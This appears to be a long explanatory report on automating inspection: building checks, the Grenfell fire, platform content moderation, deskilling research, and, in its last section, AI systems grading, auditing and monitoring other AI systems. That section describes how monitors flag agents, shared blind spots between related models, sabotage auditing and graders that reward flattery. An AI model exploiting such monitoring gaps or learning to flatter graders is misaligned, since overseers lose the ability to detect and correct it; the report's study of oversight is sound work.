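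The video call keeps the inspector and her knowledge but gives the builder control of the camera. She can ask him to turn left, but only if she has a reason to. No one would have thought to point a phone at the half-open drapes Eddie noticed in Chicago. She also can't smell gas or damp, or tap a wall and listen for a hollow sound. These limits may not matter for a routine check of one new water heater, and an inspector who doesn't spend the morning in traffic can check several more.

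Whoever plans a drone's flight decides where to look before anyone has seen anything. If people then open only the photographs in which software has marked a crack, they are doing flag-only review.

Comparing these methods with a visit requires a building whose faults are already known, because somebody has opened it up or put the faults there on purpose. An inspector's findings are not a reliable standard, since inspectors standing on the bridge in the American trial often missed cracks. A drone judged against their findings could have scored perfectly while missing the same cracks, and any others it found would have looked like false alarms.

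### Grenfell Tower

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of council flats in west London, killed 72 people in June 2017. A refurbishment finished in 2016 had covered the building in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, and the flames spread up and around the outside. The local council's building control department had to check that the refurbishment met the Building Regulations. In its final report in 2024, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the department had not properly scrutinised the design or the choice of materials and bore considerable responsibility for the building's dangerous condition.

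As in Toronto, the danger was on the list. The regulations already required the outside walls of a building to resist the spread of fire, and cladding had burned on other towers before. A surveyor from the council visited the site during the work, but the visit did little to reveal the problem with the panels, because their plastic core is sandwiched between two sheets of metal and only the metal is visible on a finished wall. A drone would have photographed the same surface. To find the problem, somebody had to read the specification, ask what the core was made of and ask for proof of how the whole wall behaved in a fire.

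Software could do some of that now. A language model can compare a specification with the regulations in minutes, however many other projects are waiting, and it might have flagged that no document showed the wall was safe. But the inquiry also found "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold the panels and the insulation. A model that relied on their claims about fire performance would have been working from misleading evidence, as would a surveyor who trusted the same brochures. The remedy would have been to doubt the paperwork and have a piece of the wall fire-tested.

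## Content moderation after human reviewers are withdrawn

American railways have halved their visual inspections, but an inspector still checks the track every week. Social media companies have gone further and withdrawn people from much of their moderation twice, first in March 2020, when the pandemic closed the moderators' offices, and again since 2025, as language models have taken over the work.

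### The spring of 2020

Before the pandemic, software at YouTube and Facebook flagged suspicious posts, and people made many of the final decisions. Many moderators couldn't do this work from home, partly because they handled users' private material. YouTube announced that its software would remove more videos without anyone checking them first. The two companies' transparency reports make it possible to compare the quarter in which the offices closed with the next.

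| 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| YouTube, removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| YouTube, videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Facebook, action on hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Facebook, action on suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 0.9 million |
| Instagram, action on suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | About 275,000 |
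| Instagram, action on child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0 million | About 480,000 |

YouTube said it chose to remove more videos than just those its software flagged with high confidence. It accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. The share of appealed removals that YouTube reversed rose from about a quarter before the change to about half afterwards. Uploaders appealed only 3% of removals, so nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong. YouTube had expected mistakes, so it put extra staff on appeals and mostly didn't penalise channels for videos removed without human review.

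Facebook's action on hate speech more than doubled, which it credited to better detection software in several languages, but its action on suicide, self-injury and child exploitation fell sharply. Facebook said it relied heavily on people to review these posts, and that their decisions also helped its software find copies. A post about self-harm may encourage it or describe recovering from it, and the older software was poor at distinguishing the two. Instagram was back to acting on about 1.3 million suicide and self-injury posts in the next quarter, when Facebook had regained some of its reviewers, so it is unlikely that the spring drop happened because people posted less about these subjects.

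Both companies lost reviewers, but YouTube removed too much and Facebook probably removed too little in the categories that needed people most. Which mistake a company makes depends partly on how certain the software must be before it acts. Facebook's appeals figures are little help in judging its accuracy, because it often couldn't offer appeals that spring. The number of decisions it reversed fell for that reason alone.

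Both companies brought people back within months. In September 2020 YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that machines couldn't be as precise as humans, and that YouTube was returning more decisions to people. Facebook said it would continue to rely on people in some areas, both to review posts and to train its technology.

### The second withdrawal

The software now replacing moderators is far more capable. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its enforcement within a few years, and that it would rely less on outside vendors. These vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* reports that Meta employs thousands of contractors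 to review posts but didn't say how many it would cut.

By June 2026, language models were handling half of the review requests that used to go to people, and Meta planned to raise this to 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. These figures come from a Financial Times report summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The Decoder's summary, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, says that Meta had already reached half in 2025. Sources told the Financial Times that Meta mainly wanted to save money to help pay for its AI investments, which Meta denies.

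TikTok is also cutting human moderators. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of them in London (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). TikTok says automated tools already account for more than 97% of its removals. It removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, so the remaining share, up to 3%, could still be over five million videos. The 97% also doesn't measure how much of the harmful material the tools find, since it would rise to 100% if TikTok dismissed every moderator, even if the tools found nothing more.

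Moderation can also harm the people who do it, which is a good reason to want fewer of them doing it. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that she saw child sexual exploitation, rapes, self-harm and animal abuse. In May 2020, with many of its moderators at home, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and similar conditions. Meta now lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks that suit AI better than people. But the categories in which Facebook's enforcement fell without reviewers in 2020 were suicide and child exploitation, which are among the worst things to look at. If newer models can judge such posts as well as people do, the case for sparing people this work is very strong.

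### How much better Meta says its models are

In November 2026 Meta said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more actual violations. In March it had reported larger gains on some tasks. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that a model for detecting adult sexual solicitation found more than twice as many violations as humans did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another model stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving away their login details that no review team had caught.

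Meta hasn't explained exactly what it counts as a mistake. If it means wrongful removals, the two November figures imply a modest improvement. Suppose reviewers remove 100 posts, 90 of them correctly. The models would remove 99 correctly and 8.7 wrongly, raising the share of correct removals from 90% to about 92%.

Meta's published accuracy figures have changed by roughly that much. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of about 91% and 92% for the end of the first half of 2026. These figures are consistent with the test results but can't confirm them, because they cover older tools and human decisions as well as the new models. They are also hard to reconcile with a general collapse in accuracy.

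It isn't clear which model produced the test results. Meta had already reported the same 13% and 10% figures in June, shortly after telling staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Either both models beat people by the same margins or Meta was repeating an old result.

### What the average leaves out

An average error rate can improve while a small group of cases gets much worse. Suppose that human reviewers make 100,000 mistakes on a million posts, and a model makes 87,000. A thousand of those posts concern a quarrel in one small town. Local reviewers get 200 of these wrong, and the model gets all of them wrong. Even counting those failures, the model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall than the human reviewers.

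Meta could partly address this by publishing results for each language and type of harm. It says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages before, and that they can adapt to regional code words and slang. Where Meta had few or no reviewers who understood a language, even a mediocre model might improve on the earlier moderation. But a system can cover a language and still be inaccurate in it, and Meta hasn't given accuracy figures by language alongside these claims.

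Even detailed results wouldn't reveal a mistake in the test itself. Meta compares the models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Only people who knew the local joke could recognize "your bus leaves on Friday" as a threat. If the experienced reviewer doesn't know the joke, she and the model will both let the post through, and the model's decision will count as correct. A harm that no rule covers yet is even harder to catch, because the reviewer has no correct label to give it.

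On the other hand, Meta's examples suggest that models can combine weak signs better than moderators. One system recognised an account takeover from a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. Meta says each change would look harmless to a person reviewing the account. The login scams that review teams had missed are similar. Fraud of this kind was already on Meta's list, so these weren't novel failures, but some were presumably new versions of it. Meta wants to use AI where scammers and drug sellers constantly change their tactics. Meta chose which of its own examples to publish.

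### What the insiders can establish

Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the AI systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts they shouldn't have. They described "skeleton teams". One employee had repeatedly tried to contact other teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could sort out a difficult case.

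The employees are well placed to know that a team has gone. Their accounts are good evidence that certain kinds of error happen, since someone who handles complaints sees them, but poor evidence of how often, because correct removals rarely produce a complaint. Both sides also have interests that could bias their accounts, since Meta's staff may fear for their jobs and Meta has billions of dollars at stake. The Guardian presumably knows who its sources are and could check some of what they said, but readers can't tell how many teams or languages those sources knew about.

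Details also get lost in retelling, as two summaries of the Guardian's report show. Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) says layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds. Using the two-thirds figure, a team of 30 would have 20 people left by Dupré's account and 10 by the other.

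Named users have made similar complaints. Constantin (2026) retells several cases from the New York Times in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*. Camille Hanson and her husband, who taught English online to nearly a million followers, lost their accounts for alleged fraud and deception. Meta rejected their appeal a week later and told them they couldn't appeal again. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, lost her accounts for alleged child exploitation material after hackers took control of them. She sent identity documents, complained to a regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

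Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these bans are evidence about what happens after a mistake, not evidence against language models. A person who looked at Rodney's account might have noticed that its owner had changed overnight and asked whether somebody had stolen it. Meta says people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but Constantin describes automated appeals and a petition for human review signed by more than 60,000 people. Meta could settle this by publishing how many of these appeals a person reads and how long they spend on each.

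### Three changes at the same time

Meta has made other changes besides automation, and each could produce some of the effects that people attribute to AI. In January 2025, more than a year before the March announcement, it ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on speech. It has also laid off staff.

The new rules may have reduced mistakes more than the models did. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% since the company began trying to remove less. A company that removes fewer posts will usually make fewer wrongful removals, even if it judges each post no better than before. The figure does not measure how much harmful material Meta left up.

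The same rules may also explain a rise in abuse. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined almost 8 million Facebook comments aimed at members of Congress before and after the changes and found that abuse had tripled. Some of the rise could reflect angrier politics. Counting the rise as a failure of the language models would be a mistake, because even a perfect model would leave up whatever Meta had decided to permit.

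Layoffs mainly affect what happens when the software is wrong or unsure. Meta planned to cut around 10% of its workforce in spring 2026, heise reports, and Constantin says those laid off included people who reviewed accounts and appeals. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, drawing on a Reuters investigation, reports that Meta had earlier planned deeper cuts, thinking it could shrink many teams by 60% because AI would let the remaining staff do as much as before. If a team loses half its people, difficult cases will wait longer even if the model makes no more mistakes than its predecessor. The employee who couldn't find anyone to talk to was describing this problem, which a more accurate model wouldn't solve.

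Meta could separate the effects by introducing the models in randomly chosen languages first, while keeping the rules and the number of reviewers unchanged. Meta says it is introducing the models in phases, so it may already have some useful comparisons.

### Who labels the sample

Precision, the share of removals that were correct, doesn't measure what a system misses. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample drawn only from posts the company has acted on. If the models stopped detecting a whole kind of threat, precision would stay the same.

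Meta has a second measure, prevalence, that can reveal misses. It is the estimated share of views that are of violating content. Meta calculates it through a form of random audit, labelling a sample of what people saw, whether or not the software had flagged it. Meta says language models helped reduce the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. This is probably the best published evidence that the models find content the old system missed.

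But Meta may have changed its method of measurement too. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, the company said it was also using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The fall in nudity appeared in the next report. In the report before that, measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to better training and procedures for reviewers. So a change in how people labelled the sample moved the figure about as much as the language models are supposed to have.

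Using AI to label the sample also weakens the audit, because the labelling model may share the blind spots of the model that removes posts. Meta hasn't said how much of the labelling AI does, and people may still check it. If people who know the local language independently labelled even a small part of the sample, their labels would show whether they disagree with the model. A check that small would still miss very rare harms.

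### Measurements from outside

The Oversight Board is a panel of human rights experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Its *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes a Polish post showing a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag. The text joked about curtains that hang themselves and about spring cleaning, and the user's profile said they were transphobic. Meta's older automated systems failed to recognise that the post urged transgender people to kill themselves. A modern language model could probably explain the joke if asked, but that doesn't show how reliably it would notice the post among billions.

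Software can also spread a person's error. A human reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images, and the software then removed copies of it across the platform. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won. Nobody at the company acted on this pattern, and the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached Meta's Oversight Board. An automatic alert for images with many successful appeals would have caught the mistake without any special insight.

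Sometimes a person outside the company notices the violation. Meta added a fake nude image resembling an American public figure to one of these banks because the media had reported on it. A similar image of an Indian public figure got no such coverage, and Meta added it only after the Board asked why it hadn't. Meta already had a rule against such images but needed somebody to tell it that this one broke the rule. Relying on journalists for this is especially bad for people who aren't famous.

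The Oversight Board's co-chairs have cautiously welcomed the new models. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues see possible benefits in languages that companies have neglected, but say AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results. The Board says in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that it has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, and in October it was still inviting public comments for a report on how companies should use such models. That report could be the first substantial outside assessment of the system, if Meta lets the Board publish what it has seen.

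The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report error rates for their automated moderation and the number of human moderators for each official EU language. This breakdown can show differences between languages that an overall average would hide. Meta's (2025) report for Facebook under this law covers January to June 2025 and can serve as a starting point for comparison. However, each company measures its own error rate, and the requirement does not cover languages such as Amharic or Burmese.

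Researchers can test how well software detects coded language by writing messages whose meaning they know. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) collects more than 300 dogwhistles, expressions that seem innocent to most people but carry a hostile meaning for some. An automated toxicity detector rated sentences as less toxic when dogwhistles replaced openly hostile terms. The language model GPT-3 recognised some kinds of dogwhistle much better than others. Current models would almost certainly do better, but they can now learn from the published glossary, so a fair test would need phrases too new for the models to have learned.

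The campaign group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the monthly rate. The increase is a reason to investigate, but the group can count only the cases it hears about, and more people may have contacted it as it became better known. The count also doesn't distinguish takedowns by the new models from takedowns by the older tools, which banned the five accounts described in the New York Times.

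### Reviewing products before anyone uses them

Meta has also automated a kind of inspection that consists mostly of noticing something new. Before it launched a feature on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, staff used to discuss how the feature might invade privacy, harm children or spread false information. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported, based on internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments.

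Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and, in most cases, gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself confirms that it has met these requirements before launch. People still review some projects, including those that involve new risks, but usually only if the team asks.

Meta says that it is automating only low-risk decisions and that human experts still deal with "novel and complex issues". But somebody has to recognise an issue as novel before sending it to the experts, and that is now often the job of engineers whose managers judge them on how quickly they launch products. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most of them aren't privacy experts. A questionnaire can cover every risk that has caused trouble before, and the model may check for those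 risks more consistently than tired reviewers would. But if a team doesn't realise that its feature could help a stalker, its answers may not include the information the model would need to detect the risk.

Human review wasn't a reliable safeguard either. A former employee told NPR that even when people did nearly all the reviews, outside scrutiny of Meta's new products regularly found problems the company should have taken more seriously. Automating some assessments may therefore lose very little. NPR's sources also gave no example of a harmful feature that the new process had approved, though it had only recently begun.

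Meta says it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. How much this helps depends on whether the auditors pick some projects at random, and whether they try out the feature or only reread the questionnaire.

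## What happens to skill when people only back up the machine

Organisations that automate an inspection often keep some people as backup. Meta says human experts still deal with novel and complex issues, and American railways must still send someone to verify the defects their machines flag. These people preserve what inspectors knew only if they can still do the work when it reaches them. Their ability can decline when a machine takes over the work that kept them in practice, which is called deskilling.

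### Taking over when something is already wrong

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why backing up a machine may be harder than doing the job it replaced. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can. Operators are left with the tasks designers couldn't automate, and must also watch the machine and take over if it fails. When they take over, something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual but have had less practice.

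Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. Beginners overcorrect, so the output swings around the target. After a long period of only watching, an expert may perform like a beginner and may not be able to tell whether a fault or their own corrections are causing the swings.

Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Some of it lasts only hours. Bainbridge mentions that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for that. The problem may also have been hard to see until the machine could no longer compensate for it.

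Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on staff who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations wouldn't have the same skills. If she was right, human backups can look more capable in the first years of automation than they will be later. The American track waiver lasts five years, and most of the inspectors working under it presumably learned their trade on the old schedule. However, her paper argues from other people's studies and doesn't measure how quickly skills fade.

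### From the mill floor to the control room

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes people who lost one kind of skill and gained another. She studied eight organisations over five years, according to Publishers Weekly's *In Age of Smart Mach*. Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* sets out her theory and the supporting passages. Paper mill workers had judged pulp by its feel and smell. When computers took over the controls, the workers had to judge it from figures on a screen, and at first they felt they "could no longer see or touch their work". A banker described a similar loss, saying that staff had "a smell for errors" under the manual systems.

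The workers now needed what Zuboff called "intellective skills", meaning abstract thinking, explicit inference and reasoning through procedures. They first had to learn which physical thing each number stood for. Many then began using the data to find trends and underlying causes that nobody could have pointed to on the mill floor. With enough practice, some of this reasoning became tacit. So moving people away from a site can create unwritten knowledge as well as destroy it. The Gujarat officials who noticed that their sensor readings looked too low were using this kind of skill.

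To gain these skills, workers needed training, access to the data, and colleagues to discuss it with. One worker told Zuboff that management was afraid to let them learn too much about the system. Some ignored the data because they felt they had been given more responsibility without more pay. Zuboff's evidence is detailed but doesn't measure whether the new skills made up for the loss of the old ones. The workers she studied had also handled pulp before they saw it as numbers, and successors without that experience might find the numbers harder to interpret.

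### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known measurement of deskilling from AI concerns colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked possible polyps on the screen. It was used only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), with a margin of error for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 endoscopists had an average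 of almost 28 years' experience. Romańczyk said the result was a surprise and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible (Fortune, 2025).

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 of the colonoscopies in question after the introduction of AI, with or without its help, compared with 795 before. Venet Osmani, an AI researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that a heavier workload might explain the fall. But the extra patients may only have filled appointments that screening had previously used. A change in the kind of patient is at least as plausible an explanation. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found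 the fall, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

Another reason for caution is that the detection rate in examinations done with AI was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% recorded before AI was introduced. If the doctors had become worse only when working alone, and the software helped as much as it had in an earlier trial, the rate with AI should have been higher than before. Something else may have lowered the rates both with and without AI, although the drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that AI's apparent benefit in randomised trials comes partly from doctors doing worse without it.

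### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no deskilling in Norway. It shares a researcher, Yuichi Mori, with the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

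| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance differed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish effect might therefore be a temporary habit that disappears once doctors no longer expect help.

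The Norwegian result isn't strong evidence that doctors keep their skills, though. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience during the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The study also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. The Polish doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, so they may have been missing mainly small growths that the Norwegian study would not have counted.

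*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms didn't decline. This is harder to attribute to a temporary habit wearing off, because the centre was still using AI, but ordinary learning over three years could again have concealed a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. In reply to letters about that study, the Polish researchers say it was meant to generate hypotheses. One of the letters is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025).

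### Looking where the machine points

People can also perform worse without having lost any skill, for example because of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was marking polyps for them, and another in which people reading mammograms detected cancer less well when they expected help from AI. The mammogram result is more worrying, because fewer eye movements might only mean a more efficient search.

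Reviewers also have a social reason to agree with the machine. Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that someone who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision. A reviewer who sees the machine's verdict first may therefore repeat its mistakes, even if she would have caught them on her own. An agency can reduce this risk by having her record her judgment before she sees the verdict.

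### Waiting for something rare

Watching a machine that is nearly always right is difficult in itself. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying how long radar operators could work, had people watch a pointer that moved one step every second and occasionally skipped a step. They noticed fewer skips after the first half hour. A break or feedback on their performance helped, but urging them to pay attention didn't. Bainbridge concluded from such studies that nobody can effectively watch for rare abnormalities for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do it, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm isn't working.

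People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short searches. In laboratory tests where at most 10% of images contain a target, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets. The usual explanation, described in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), is that people give up sooner on images that seem empty and want stronger evidence before they report anything. A drop in false alarms suggests the second change. Under some conditions the opposite happens, and people start to count milder cases as targets because clear ones are scarce. An inspector who seldom sees a serious violation might similarly start to cite trivial ones.

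A better machine can make its human reviewer worse. Suppose a machine is wrong in one case in 20 and the reviewer misses 10% of its errors, so one error in 200 cases gets past both. The machine is then improved until it is wrong in only one case in 2,000, but the reviewer now hardly ever sees an error and misses 40% of them. Together they now let through only one error in 5,000 cases, 25 times fewer than before, even though the reviewer has become much less reliable. But improving a machine on known failures doesn't necessarily make novel ones less common, so more of those may get through if the reviewer has become less watchful.

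### How a reserve could run down

By Bainbridge's argument, a reserve of inspectors might gradually lose its value, starting when the inspectors see fewer routine cases. Suppose an inspector used to visit 500 sites a year and now visits only the 50 that a machine flags. She still gets practice with faults, perhaps more per visit than before, but she rarely sees an ordinary site.

Her sense of what is normal then weakens. American track inspectors say that frequent visits keep them familiar with their territory. An inspector who sees only suspicious sites is comparing them with memories that get older every year. She may also start to see bad conditions as normal, as Bill did in Chicago's poorer neighbourhoods.

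When she retires, her replacement may never have developed that sense of normal. Beginners learn from routine cases, and the machine now handles most of those. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* reports an editorial's warning that AI could become a crutch for trainee endoscopists and hide gaps in their skills until someone takes it away. The less experienced Norwegians partly fit this description, since they found more polyps with AI but kept no clear gain afterwards. The customer support agents in Brynjolfsson's study did keep some of their gains when their assistant broke down. A suggested reply may teach more than a box drawn around a polyp, because the agent can read and reuse it.

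Finally, the machine gets fewer new labels, mostly from sites it had already flagged, so it can become less accurate when conditions change. By then, the inspectors will also be less able to notice the decline.

None of these studies followed all four steps in one workplace, and the step from fewer inspections to a worse machine is an inference. That step doesn't have to happen everywhere, because laboratory tests, breakdowns and customer complaints can provide labels without an inspector.

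### Practising on purpose

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them a simulator if that isn't practical. A very simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, but a trainer can use faults the trainee has never met, so that the trainee practises working out what is wrong instead of following instructions. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest spending on training because their operators so rarely have to step in, though that also makes the expense hardest for a manager to justify.

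van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate checks of how well doctors perform with and without it. Inspectorates could do much the same through random audits. If an inspector visits a randomly chosen site before she sees the machine's result, she gets practice and sees an ordinary site. She can bring a trainee, and her findings give the machine a new label. Rotating staff between the office and the field would also help those who read sensor data to learn what the numbers refer to.

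Supervisors can add old cases with known faults to a reviewer's queue so that the reviewer encounters faults more often. Bainbridge warned against making the computer itself fail more often for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting it.

### Skills that people can let go

Some skills aren't worth the effort of preserving. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people can focus on something else. An endoscopist might spend less time scanning every frame and more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They compare this to using calculators and autopilots. Autopilots are a less reassuring example because, as the Polish researchers reply, heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual skills.

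How much a loss of skill matters depends partly on what happens when the machine stops. A pilot has to keep the aircraft flying, but if a sensor fails at a rendering plant, the regulator will usually have time to repair it or send somebody with sampling equipment. Inspectorates can therefore safely lose some skills that airlines can't. Judging smoke density by eye is probably one, since surveyors in Surat did it poorly and the sensors did it much better. The ability to notice a new kind of failure is riskier to lose, because such a failure may go undetected even though a broken sensor soon becomes obvious.

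### From colonoscopy to inspection

The medical results apply only partly to inspectors. The Polish doctors still did every colonoscopy themselves, and did more of them than before, so a lack of practice with the procedure didn't cause their detection rate to fall. Inspectors who stop visiting sites lose their practice altogether, as Bainbridge's operators did, so their skills could decline further, though none of these studies measured how far.

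Colonoscopy also involves a familiar target. Doctors found adenomas in about a quarter of the Polish patients, and a laboratory can confirm what a growth was. Inspectors often get much poorer feedback. The colonoscopy studies also didn't test whether anyone noticed a problem that wasn't on a list. The experiments on rare targets apply more directly to people who look at a steady stream of images or posts, such as drone photographs or a moderator's queue, than to an inspector who walks around and chooses where to look.

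An inspectorate could measure its deskilling fairly cheaply by recording what inspectors find at randomly chosen sites before they see the machine's results, then using a second inspector or laboratory tests to check what they missed. Comparing new recruits with people who trained before automation would be especially useful, but the inspectorate would have to start while it still employed both.

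## How well AI systems review other AI systems

Companies that build AI systems now use other AI systems to do much of the checking, mainly because there is too much for people to read. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released an auditing tool called Petri in October 2025 and said that the range of things a model might do "far exceeds what researchers can manually test". The systems under review are only a few years old, so there is no earlier generation of veteran inspectors, as there was in the paper mills and on the railways, and less experience to lose. But a person reading transcripts may still notice something an automated reviewer misses, and researchers have begun to measure how often each finds a flaw.

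### Where models do the reading

A new model's first automated reviewer is a grader. During training, the model gives several answers to a question, the grader scores them, and the model is adjusted to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. People used to grade answers by choosing the better of two. Developers then trained models to predict those choices, and later had language models compare answers using written principles. People still write the principles and can check samples of the scores. An inspector's mistake usually affects one site, but a grader's mistake becomes part of the model, which learns to flatter if the grader gives flattery high marks.

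Before release, the developer runs the model on fixed sets of test questions. Many answers are free text with no single correct wording, so a grader marks these too. Then an automated auditor tests the model more freely. This AI agent plays a user or an employer, sets up situations in which the model might misbehave, and scores what happens.

Once people are using the model, a monitor reads what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that one advanced AI agent typically reviews another's actions and the text in which it plans them. An alarm can trigger automatic safeguards or bring in a human reviewer, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026).

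| Stage | What the AI reviewer does | What people used to read | What people typically still read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Scores or compares answers | Pairs of answers | Samples of the scores |
| Tests before release | Marks answers to set questions | The answers | Overall results and some answers |
| Audit before release | Converses with the model and scores the transcripts | Their own conversations with the model | The transcripts with the highest scores |
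| Monitoring in use | Flags suspicious actions | Logs, while there were few of them | Flagged cases |

In audits and monitoring, people therefore mostly review only what an AI has flagged. The AI doing the review is also often closely related to the one being reviewed. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data for the next ones, write research code, monitor AI agents on the company's systems and assess newly trained models. A blind spot in Claude could affect both what a new model learns and whether anyone notices the resulting flaw.

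### How well graders agree with people

On ordinary questions, AI graders agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge of chatbot answers in 2023. Excluding ties, it picked the same winner as an expert 85% of the time, while two experts agreed 81% of the time. But when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. When its verdict changed, it had usually favoured whichever answer came first. Some weaker judges also preferred answers padded with repetition. Today's graders are far more capable, and a developer can reduce the order problem by running every comparison in both orders.

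*Great Models Think Alike* found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. This bias is harder to remove, since swapping the order of the answers doesn't help.

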